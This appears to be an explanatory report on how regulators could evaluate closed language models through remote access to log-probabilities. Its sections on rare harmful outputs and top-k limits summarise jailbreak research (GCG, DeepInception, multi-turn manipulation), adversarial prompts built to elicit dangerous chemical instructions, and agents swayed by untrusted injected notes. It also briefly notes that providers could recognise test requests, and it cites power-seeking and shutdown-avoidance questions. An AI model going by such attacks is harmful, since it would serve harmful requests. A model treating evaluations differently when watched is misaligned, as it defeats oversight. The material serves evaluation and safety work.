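# Running required AI evaluations on closed models through remote access to log-probabilities

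## Log-probabilities and what closed models return today

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use these probabilities to pick words, but show only the words. Most users need nothing more, but a regulator might want to run tests that require the probability a model assigns to a particular text, including text it would hardly ever write on its own.

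When anyone can download a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), a tester can run the model and read the probabilities directly. The provider of a closed model, the company that holds the weights and serves the model, does not publish them, so outsiders can reach the model only through an interface. An evaluator, which may be a regulator, a public institute or an independent body, gets only what that interface returns. It therefore needs a way to get the probabilities without the weights.

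### From logits to log-probabilities

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries or more. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out what happens at each position in a text. The model first computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. In symbols, with z(i) for the logit of token i and the sum running over every token j in the vocabulary:

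p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The log-probability of a token, or logprob for short, is the natural logarithm of p(i).

An example from Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, shows why anyone would want the number. A camper named Marissa has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that has picked up how the physical world works should find "leaves" a more probable next word than "water", although neither may be its first choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary held only four tokens:

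| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clothes | 5.0 | 0.704 | −0.35 |
| towels | 4.0 | 0.259 | −1.35 |
| leaves | 2.0 | 0.035 | −3.35 |
| water | −1.0 | 0.0017 | −6.35 |

A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the token. Each value in the last column is the logit minus 5.35, the logarithm of the sum in the softmax, so the gaps between tokens stay the same. The value for "leaves" is 3 higher than the value for "water" in both columns. Since e cubed is about 20, the model assigns "leaves" about twenty times the probability of "water" and passes the test.

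Logarithms also make longer texts easier to handle. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it, so the passage's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the model gave "dry" a log-probability of −2.0 and "leaves" −0.5 after it, the phrase "dry leaves" would have a log-probability of −2.5, or a probability of about 8 per cent.

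Most services divide all logits by a number called the temperature, then pick the next token at random according to the resulting probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the imaginary model above would pick "clothes" about 88 per cent of the time instead of 70. Chauvin and colleagues define log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, so the figure for "clothes" stays at −0.35 whatever the sampling temperature. An evaluator should ask the provider to confirm that its interface uses the same definition.

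### Where log-probabilities sit among the kinds of access

Black-box access lets an evaluator see only a model's outputs, as a visitor to a chat website does. White-box access gives the evaluator the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it reads) and the gradients (which show how the output would change if the weights changed). Grey-box access lies between them and provides outputs plus some internal signals. Log-probabilities are grey-box signals because they come from inside the model, but the evaluator can receive them without receiving the weights.

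Michaelov and colleagues use "closed" only for systems that return just text, which makes "closed model" and "black box" equivalent. In the wider sense used here, a closed model may also offer grey-box access, and some do.

Grey-box access varies, though, and a provider that says it "supports logprobs" may mean any of several things. The most limited version returns log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generated. If the imaginary model above wrote "clothes", the interface would return only −0.35, which tells the evaluator the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

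A more permissive interface also returns top-k logprobs, the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position, whether or not the model picked them. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), an interface specification, defines its "top_logprobs" setting as the number of most likely tokens to return at each position. With k set to 2, the evaluator in the pillow example would get "clothes" and "towels", but neither of the words under test. The evaluator could calculate an upper limit for both words, since the two listed tokens leave only 0.037 of the probability for all the others. But the limit is the same for "leaves" as for "water", so it would not reveal the twentyfold difference the test was meant to measure. Raising k to 20 helps only a little when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and the test is about unlikely text. Chauvin and colleagues had the same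 problem when a token appeared in some responses and was missing from others. They filled in the lowest value on the returned list, because the true one could not be higher. That approximation is good enough for their purpose, detecting changes in a model over time, but a test that compares two unlikely continuations needs the actual values.

Target-token scoring closes the gap by letting the evaluator supply the text and returning the log-probability of each token in it, whether or not the model would have written it. This form matters most for evaluation because the evaluator chooses what to measure. Every model gets the same question, and the result doesn't depend on what a model happened to say. It is also technically straightforward, since a model already computes a full set of logits at each position as it reads a text, and scoring that text means keeping numbers that would otherwise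 be discarded.

### Why the workarounds fall short

An evaluator with only top-k access can try to rebuild a target score one token at a time. It sends the text up to some point, requests one more token and looks for the next target token in the returned list. The target token must appear in the list at every position, because a single miss leaves the sum of log-probabilities incomplete. The interface must also let the model continue the evaluator's text, whereas a chat interface usually has the model reply to it. A minimum output length is a smaller obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that on 24 September 2025 OpenAI began to refuse requests made through the gateway OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models, although OpenAI's own interface still accepted them.

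Evaluators could also ask the model in words which of two sentences is grammatical, or how likely the word "leaves" is. Michaelov and colleagues object to both. Asking about grammar tests the model's ability to answer questions about grammar. Earlier research suggests that this favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so closed models may look better than they are. And a probability given in words is not guaranteed to match the one in the model's output distribution.

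*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) gives some reason to worry less. It compares two ways of getting a graded score from models judging the quality of summaries. G-Eval, an established method, computes the score from the log-probabilities of the rating tokens. The alternative prompts the model to argue both sides and then state its confidence from 0 to 100. On tasks where human raters disagreed more, the log-probability method held up better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

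The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Hsiao asks how closely a model's grades for a text match human ratings, and for that task a stated confidence that draws on more than token probabilities may well be an advantage. But an evaluator who wants the probability a model assigns to a given sentence can't get it by writing a better prompt.

### What providers offer

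Google's record shows that a provider can withdraw access soon after granting it. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. According to Hsiao, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned up to 20 alternatives per position. The newer 3.x models do not return log-probabilities, though Hsiao is inconsistent about which model the withdrawal began with, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main text and 3.0 Pro in the appendix.

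A thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, offers a likely explanation. A user there reports that log-probabilities worked on the preview versions of both models until one day both began returning an error that the feature was unsupported. If that is right, Google switched the feature off for models already in service, so which version appears to be the first without it depends on when one checked. This is only one user's report, but it is consistent with both of Hsiao's statements.

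The change seems to be deliberate. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on the same forum whether the missing feature was a bug or a decision. The reply was that it is "WAI" ("working as intended") and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities, with no reason given. A forum reply is weaker evidence than product documentation, so an evaluator planning around it should get the answer from Google in writing.

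Older Gemini models don't reliably return log-probabilities either. A user reports in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that the same code returned log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash one day and an error the next, though J_Kvt found the feature working on that model. Another user reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface lacks the log-probability settings of the older one.

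Anthropic's case is simpler. Hsiao lists every Claude model as returning no log-probabilities and says that Claude never has.

OpenAI is the most complicated of the three. In Hsiao's table, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return up to 20 alternatives, o1 and GPT-5 return nothing, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return up to 5, depending on configuration. The relevant setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much hidden working text the model writes before it answers. In the OpenAI community forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users compared their own tests. With reasoning set to "none", GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token. Requests for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but produced server errors on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. One participant later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 while GPT-5.4 mini still failed, so the limit of 5 may not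 have held for long.

OpenAI's newest models narrow access further. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request in which reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so GPT-6.1 Sol can't return log-probabilities either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. These three probably still return log-probabilities with reasoning off, but the guide doesn't state this outright, and a test call would settle it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, and their changelog entry doesn't mention log-probabilities.

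Hsiao describes GPT as the one leading family that still returns log-probabilities. That was accurate for the models in the study, which went up to GPT-5.4, but it no longer holds for GPT-6 Astra.

When a model writes hidden reasoning before it answers, the probability of its answer depends on text the evaluator cannot see. Switching reasoning off removes this problem, but it tests the model in a mode that many users never encounter. GPT-6.1 Terra, for instance, runs at medium reasoning effort unless the developer changes it. An evaluation report should therefore state when a score was measured with reasoning effort set to "none".

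| Models | Log-probabilities of generated text | Largest k | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 | Hsiao |
| o1, GPT-5 | No | – | Hsiao |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Depends on configuration | 5 (one user later got 20 on GPT-5.4) | Hsiao; *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No, by implication | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Probably, with reasoning off | Not stated | OpenAI |
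| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 | Hsiao |
| Gemini 3.x | No longer | – | Hsiao; J_Kvt |
| Claude, all models | No | – | Hsiao |

The best count for the wider market comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. They sent the single letter "x" to 813 endpoints, each being one model as served by one provider, and 710 answered. When they repeated the request and asked for log-probabilities, 164 endpoints returned them, or 23 per cent of the 710. Fireworks AI and Azure gave 5 values per position, xAI gave 8 and the other providers gave 20.

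The 23 per cent covers open-weight models as well as closed ones, so it is not the share of closed models that offer log-probabilities. Many of the 164 endpoints serve open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, whose weights an evaluator could download instead of using the interface. The more useful finding for closed models is that every xAI model available on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities in 2025, so a company can sell a closed model at scale and still expose some log-probabilities.

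All of this concerns text that the model generated. For text that the evaluator supplies, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model, as of March 2026, that had returned the probabilities of user-selected tokens or the full distribution since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early commercial model from AI21 Labs. OpenAI has retired GPT-3. The ten researchers may have missed an obscure exception. Still, companies once sold target-token scoring on proprietary models as an ordinary commercial service, and the leading providers no longer do.

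Even where an interface returns log-probabilities, they describe the whole system that answered the request. Michaelov and colleagues note that a commercial service may put a hidden system prompt before the user's text and filter the output, so a log-probability may be conditional on words the evaluator never saw. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt over two weeks, and the values fluctuated around an average, partly because a server processes many users' requests together and partly because successive requests may land on different hardware. An evaluator should therefore repeat each measurement and report the spread.

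### What each side is protecting

The evaluator needs target scores, which commercial interfaces don't supply. The provider could fix this most simply by handing over the weights, but those are the main thing it has to protect. Providers also have reason to worry about sharing log-probabilities, since researchers have used them to extract details of a model's internal design.

The evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret. A provider that has seen them can train on them, or recognise them when they arrive and treat them differently. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognise the requests used in their own monitoring method and give steady answers only to those. Every request through an ordinary commercial interface passes the question to the provider, so adding target-token scoring to today's interfaces would give the evaluator the log-probabilities it needs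 but still expose its test.

Two techniques address different parts of this conflict. In deferred remote execution, the evaluator writes code on its own machine, and the host runs it beside the model and returns only chosen results. Michaelov and colleagues point to a working version for open-weight models, which combines the software library nnsight with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service that gives researchers free access to the internal states of models it hosts. The second technique is a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

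## Choosing an evaluation that needs log-probabilities

Remote execution and secure enclaves take time to set up and need the provider's cooperation, so an evaluator should work out which log-probabilities the test requires, if any, before asking for either. Some tests need the log-probability of every token in a long document, while others need only a few or none.

### Multiple-choice scoring

Multiple-choice tests are the most familiar use of target-token scoring. The evaluator gives the model a question, attaches each possible answer in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. For a question x and an answer y of L tokens, the total is:

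S(y) = Σ log p(y(i) | x, y(1), …, y(i−1)), with i running from 1 to L

The vertical bar means "given".

Scoring with log-probabilities is already standard practice. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, notes that lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, scores hundreds of benchmarks this way. If a regulator adopts an existing benchmark, the usual code for it may therefore not run on a closed model.

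Every extra token adds a negative number, so the plain sum favours short answers. The usual correction is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, giving S(y) / L. Suppose one answer has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.2 and −1.8, and another has four tokens at −2.0, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.6. The short answer has the higher total (−3.0 against −4.0), but the long one has the higher average (−1.0 against −1.5).

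Neither summing nor averaging an answer's token log-probabilities is right in every case. Averaging can favour long answers that contain very predictable tokens, such as the second half of a long word. An evaluator should pick the rule before seeing any results and ask the provider for each token's log-probability, or at least the total and the token count, so that anyone can check the outcome under both rules.

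Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) scored open and closed models differently in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a test of 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions with three options each. They scored five open-weight models by average log-probability. They had no access to log-probabilities for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so they told each model to reply with an option number in a fixed format and marked any badly formatted reply as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9 per cent, GPT-5 90.6 and the best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, 89.4. Because each model was scored by only one method, nobody can tell how much of the 1.5-point gap between Claude and Qwen comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

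An evaluator can also list the options in the prompt and score only their labels, such as A, B and C. Each answer is then a single token, and a top-k list will often contain all of them. But the order and phrasing of the options can sway which label a model chooses, which Raimondi and colleagues give as one reason for scoring the answers themselves.

### Perplexity

The same calculation works for a whole document. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, define log-perplexity as the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of N tokens t(1) to t(N):

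log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(t(n) | t(1), …, t(n−1))

Perplexity is e raised to the negative of a model's average log-probability per token. If that average is −2.3 on a text, the perplexity is about 10, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A regulator could use perplexity to check, for example, whether a model handles legal documents much worse in a minority language than in English.

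Comparing perplexity between models needs care because models divide text into tokens differently. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) converted the same 47 phrases into tokens for four open models and got between 74 and 102 distinct tokens, depending on the model. If two models give a text the same total log-probability, the one that splits it into more tokens gets a lower perplexity, because perplexity is calculated from the average per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes instead avoids this, and the evaluator needs only the text's total log-probability.

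Radvand and colleagues use log-perplexity to decide whether a particular model wrote a given text. If it did, the text's log-perplexity settles near the model's entropy as the text gets longer. Entropy here measures the uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions. If a person or a sufficiently different model wrote the text, the log-perplexity settles at a different value. They prove that the risks of false positives and false negatives both fall exponentially with the length of the text.

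This test needs the entropy at each position as well as the target-token scores. The entropy is −Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over every token in the vocabulary, so computing it requires the full distribution. The host could do this instead of the evaluator and return one extra number per position.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 0.8. The evaluator first turns the scores for the possible answers into probabilities that add up to one:

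P(y) = exp(S(y)) / Σ exp(S(y′)), with the sum running over all the answers on offer

Scores of −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, for example, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The evaluator then sorts the model's answers into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, where n(b) is the number of answers in group b and N the number overall:

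Error = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.9 confidence and gets 75 right, then gives another 100 with 0.6 confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second, so the calibration error is the average of the two, or 7.5 per cent.

Katz applies the same idea to rating scales. The evaluator asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and records the log-probability of each digit instead of having the model generate one. In tests that included identifying figurative language and causal claims, entropy across the scale tended to be higher for ambiguous items than for easy ones, a difference that a single generated digit would not show.

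Calibration requires scores for the wrong answers as well as the right one, and it is sensitive to how answers are written. "Paris", "PARIS" and "Paris" with a space in front are different tokens that share the probability of one answer, so an evaluator who scores only one of them will understate the model's confidence. Katz addresses this by keeping the format consistent and testing several response formats. An evaluator can also add up the probabilities of the likely variants if the interface will score them all.

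### Test questions in the training data

A high benchmark score means little if the model saw the questions during training. Raimondi and colleagues guarded against this by writing all their questions from scratch. But they sent the questions to three closed models while checking for errors, and have since published the whole set online, so the protection is much weaker for models trained later.

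Log-probabilities can help an evaluator check whether a model has memorised a test question, because models tend to assign unusually high probability to memorised text. The evaluator could compare the question's log-perplexity with that of several paraphrases. A lower value for the original is weak evidence of memorisation on its own, since the original may simply be better written.

A permutation test removes that explanation. The evaluator joins the questions in their published order, scores the whole text and then does the same with the questions in random orders. If the published order was arbitrary and the model never saw the file, that order should have no advantage over the others. The probability of so high a score arising by chance is:

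p = (1 + number of shuffled versions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffled versions)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffled versions, p is 0.01. The test fails if someone sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, because a model can assign a sensible order a higher probability even if it never saw the questions in training. It also misses a model that learned the questions in a different order or from paraphrases, so a negative result does not rule out contamination.

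The test requires target-token scoring of long supplied texts, which no top-k interface can replace. But the provider has to release only one number per ordering.

### Rare harmful outputs

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a model gives instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A model that refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will look safe in a test of a few hundred prompts, but it will still fail sometimes in a service that handles millions of requests.

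Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with what they call the elicitation probability: the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. If the elicitation probabilities of n prompts are p(1) to p(n), the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once is:

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n))

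With 10,000 prompts at a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the aggregate risk is 63 per cent.

Measuring probabilities this small by sampling takes many samples. An output with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n samples, which reaches 95 per cent when n is about 3/p. Seeing it once gives only a very rough estimate of p. The relative standard error (the typical error as a share of the true value) is √((1 − p) / (np)), so reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 100/p samples.

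| Probability of the output | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Samples for a 10% relative standard error | Forward passes to score it as one fixed string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 1 million | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 100 million | 1 |

A forward pass is one run of the model over a text. Since the evaluator supplies the whole string, the model can process all its tokens in one pass, and the computation needed doesn't depend on how unlikely the string is. The advantage over sampling grows quickly with the string's length. A sentence of 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, has a probability of about 4 in a billion. An evaluator would need some 730 million samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

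One pass gives the string's probability at a temperature of 1. A service that samples at a lower temperature, or discards unlikely tokens before sampling, will produce the string at a different rate, usually lower. The evaluator therefore needs the service's sampling settings to predict how often it will produce the string.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran this kind of test on Anthropic's proprietary models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the two base models behind them. For each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, they generated 100,000 prompts that tried to get instructions out of the model. They then measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence after each prompt. So target-token scoring for rare outputs has worked on closed models when their developer ran it. An outside evaluator could not repeat the test through Anthropic's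 public interface, which returns no log-probabilities.

The method uses a small test to predict the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a large deployment. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of prompts. The forecast value of −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 1 in a million and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 100,000, the method predicts about 1 in 15,000 for the worst in 10,000 and 1 in 3,000 for the worst in 100,000.

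Across all settings, 72 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86 per cent when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This accuracy is enough to flag a problem before release but not to certify that a model stays below a legal limit. The forecasts also depend on real users writing the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, and determined attackers won't do that.

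A harder problem is that a model can give the same harmful instructions in thousands of wordings, so the probability of one fixed sentence is only a lower bound, possibly a very loose one, on the probability of the behaviour. Jones and colleagues tried scoring only the key ingredient's name, given the first part of the sentence. This produced higher probabilities with as little compute, but it applies to an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply.

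They had to go back to sampling to count any response that contained the ingredient's name, because the name could appear anywhere in the response and log-probabilities could not supply the numbers for the forecasts. They drew 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where too few prompts produced a response with the name, for 10,000 prompts in total. The forecasts based on these samples remained accurate.

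Fixed-string scoring suits behaviours with few possible wordings, such as a password, a memorised passage, a specific command or a choice between two options. Jones and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two-option questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different system prompts. Their forecasts were off by an average of about 15 per cent (0.06 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with a factor of 50 (1.7 on the same scale) for the harmful sentences. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

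### Where top-k lists fail

In the pillow example, a top-k list left out both words being tested. Park and colleagues measured how much such omissions matter for diagnosing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. At each token the model generates, their method subtracts the average score of a list of refusal tokens (from words such as "Sorry" and "illegal") from the average score of a list of compliance tokens (from words such as "Sure" and "Step"). Log-probabilities work as well as logits here because the differences between tokens' scores are the same in both.

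With full logits from four open models, the method gave information that a success rate does not. One attack on Llama succeeded 55.0 per cent of the time and a different attack on Mistral 56.7 per cent, yet the balance between compliance and refusal followed clearly different paths in the two cases. Its average over the first five tokens gave an early sign of whether a jailbreak would succeed, scoring 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

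Park and colleagues then simulated a top-k interface on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They hid all but the k highest logits, recomputed the measure from the listed words that were still visible, and calculated its correlation with the original measure. A correlation of 1 would mean that hiding the other logits lost no information.

| Attack | Correlation at k = 20 | At k = 100 | At k = 200 | Refusal tokens still visible at k = 200 |
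|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation over several turns | −0.12 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 10.6% |
| Machine-optimised suffix (GCG) | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 10.9% |
| Prompt template (DeepInception) | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 6.5% |

At k = 20, the most that leading commercial interfaces have offered, the signal disappeared for all three attacks. Raising k to 200 restored part of it for two of them but none for GCG. These results come from a simulation on one small model, and Park and colleagues dropped missing tokens from the average. Filling in an upper limit for those tokens might have worked somewhat better, but about nine in ten refusal tokens were still missing at k = 200, so a better way of filling gaps would have had little data to use.

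Park and colleagues need log-probabilities for about 100 chosen tokens at each position, wherever those tokens rank. The return format must therefore cover requested tokens, rather than just a longer list of top-ranked ones. This differs from scoring a supplied text because the model writes its own response and the evaluator chooses which alternatives to look up at each position.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, ran into the same limit when they tried to extend an audit to closed models. They study AI agents that choose actions, such as sending an email, on the basis of mixed information. If an agent has a trusted directory entry for Alice and an untrusted note with another address, it may pick the right address and still be swayed by the note. The audit scores a fixed correct action by its log-odds, where q(i) is the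 probability of the action's i-th token:

Score = Σ [log q(i) − log(1 − q(i))]

Across four open models and 450 tasks, adding a competing claim lowered the correct action's score by an average of 1.10 when the claim was labelled untrusted and 2.08 when it was labelled trusted. Switching the label changed the action in only 5.4 per cent of cases, so an evaluation that recorded only the actions would have missed most of the effect.

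Liao and colleagues could get only top-k log-probabilities for generated tokens from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they asked each model whether the proposed action had support. They compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" before and after removing the unauthorised claims, and expected larger shifts on tasks where the claims had strongly influenced the open models. GPT-4o-mini's average shift was larger on those tasks, at 3.69 compared with 2.98 on the others. GPT-4o's average shift was slightly smaller on those tasks, at 1.41 compared with 1.45.

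That result is hard to interpret. GPT-4o may respond to different tasks than the open models do, or the yes/no question may be too insensitive to detect the effect. On two open models, where Liao and colleagues could compare the methods directly, results from yes/no questions correlated at about 0.75 with those from target-token scoring. The yes/no questions therefore keep some of the signal but lose enough to leave a null result ambiguous. Even "yes" and "no" were sometimes missing from the list, and under one wording of the question, Liao and colleagues had to discard five GPT-4o-mini results for that reason.

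### Models that reason before they answer

All the formulas so far assume that the answer follows directly from the prompt. With a reasoning model, it also depends on the hidden working text, or chain of thought, that the model writes first. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over every chain the model might write:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(chain | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, chain)

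Suppose a model can write only two chains of thought in response to a harmful request. In one it concludes that it should refuse, and in the other it decides that the request is harmless fiction.

| Chain | Probability of the chain | Probability of a harmful answer after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I should refuse" | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| "This is fiction" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0600 |
| Total | 1.0 | – | 0.0609 |

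The true probability of a harmful answer is about 6 per cent. An evaluator who lets the model write one chain of reasoning and then scores the harmful answer will usually get 0.1 per cent (60 times too low) and occasionally 60 per cent (10 times too high). Scoring the answer with reasoning switched off gives another number.

The evaluator can solve this by sampling many chains, scoring the answer after each one and averaging the probabilities. Averaging the log-probabilities and converting back would give the wrong result, which in the example is 0.2 per cent.

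Scoring sampled chains is never less precise than sampling the same number of complete answers and counting the harmful ones, but it may not be much better. In the two-chain example, reaching a 10 per cent relative standard error takes about 870 scored chains or about 1,540 sampled answers. How much scoring reduces the sample needed depends on whether harm is rare after every chain or follows only from rare chains. If every chain leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, scoring after a single chain is enough. If harm follows only from a chain that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about 30,000 chains to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and target-token scoring loses its main advantage.

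Jones and colleagues scored their sentence immediately after the prompt, which was correct for models that answer without hidden reasoning. Applying the same method to a reasoning model requires access to its chains of thought, which outsiders often don't have. However, code running on the provider's side could sample the chains, score the answer after each one and return only the average score.

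Perplexity and contamination tests avoid most of this problem because they use the probability a model assigns to a document it is given, which the evaluator can measure with reasoning switched off.

### Could an evaluator do without log-probabilities?

Providers might reasonably object that evaluators don't need log-probabilities, and this is largely true for measuring plain accuracy on questions with a right answer. Raimondi and colleagues got usable results from closed models by asking them to answer with an option number, and a regulator who wants a fair comparison can test every model that way, including the open ones.

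Sampling can also work better than the rare-output figures suggest. Radvand and colleagues extended their authorship test to models that return only text by estimating the probabilities from repeated samples. With 1,000 samples, the test performed nearly as well as it did with exact probabilities in most settings, though some needed more. Sampling suits attribution because the test averages over many tokens, most of them fairly likely. However, at 1,000 samples per position, a 500-token text takes half a million requests. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so this approach does not help with a single unlikely string.

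The most direct challenge comes from Hsiao, who found that stated confidence now beats log-probabilities at one task, grading the quality of text. In the main dataset, experts rated 17 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts agreed closely on whether a summary was factually consistent with its article (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), less on coherence (0.55) and least on relevance (0.40). For each model and method, Hsiao calculated how well the model's scores reproduced the experts' ranking of the summaries, and how much that match weakened as the experts agreed less.

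With the two newer GPT models, the match weakened less for stated confidence. A method could pass this test by being equally poor at everything, but Hsiao also compares the match itself, which improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 for stated confidence and fluctuated for the log-probability method. The evidence is still thin because it covers four models from one company, and Hsiao plots the comparison without a table of values.

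The numbers that Hsiao does tabulate compare different ways of asking for confidence. Besides making the model argue both sides, the preferred prompt warns it that it has been overconfident. Across 16 models, this made the match with expert rankings less dependent on how far the experts agreed, flattening the slope by 0.143. On 2,700 fact-checking examples, it also reduced calibration error for every model tested:

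| Model | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, preferred prompt | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |

Hsiao attributes the shift to the fact that the newer models kept their accuracy under the longer prompt. But they were not better calibrated. GPT-5.4's error with the preferred prompt was more than twice GPT-4o's. Stated confidence also depends heavily on wording. The warning about overconfidence alone cut GPT-4.1's error from 11.2 to 4.0 per cent. A regulator using this method would have to fix the prompt in advance, and a provider could then train its model to do well on that prompt.

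Hsiao's finding is a good reason not to demand log-probabilities for AI graders. For calibration, the evaluator should test the confidence people rely on, whether that is a percentage users read in the model's reply or log-probabilities used by downstream software. Hsiao leaves out tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the result doesn't settle how to score multiple-choice tests. It has no bearing on perplexity, contamination checks or the probability of a fixed harmful string.

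### The least access each evaluation needs

Where only a total has to come back, the host can keep the values for individual tokens.

| Evaluation | Least access | What has to come back | Is a top-k list enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, model names an option | Black-box | The option | Not needed |
| Multiple choice, scoring the answer text | Target-token scoring | Total and token count for each answer | Only if every answer is one token and appears in the list |
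| Perplexity | Target-token scoring | Total and length of each text | No |
| Whether a model wrote a text | Black-box with heavy sampling; target-token scoring plus entropy for exact values | Sampled tokens, or total log-probability and total entropy | No |
| Calibration of stated confidence | Black-box | Answer and stated percentage | Not needed |
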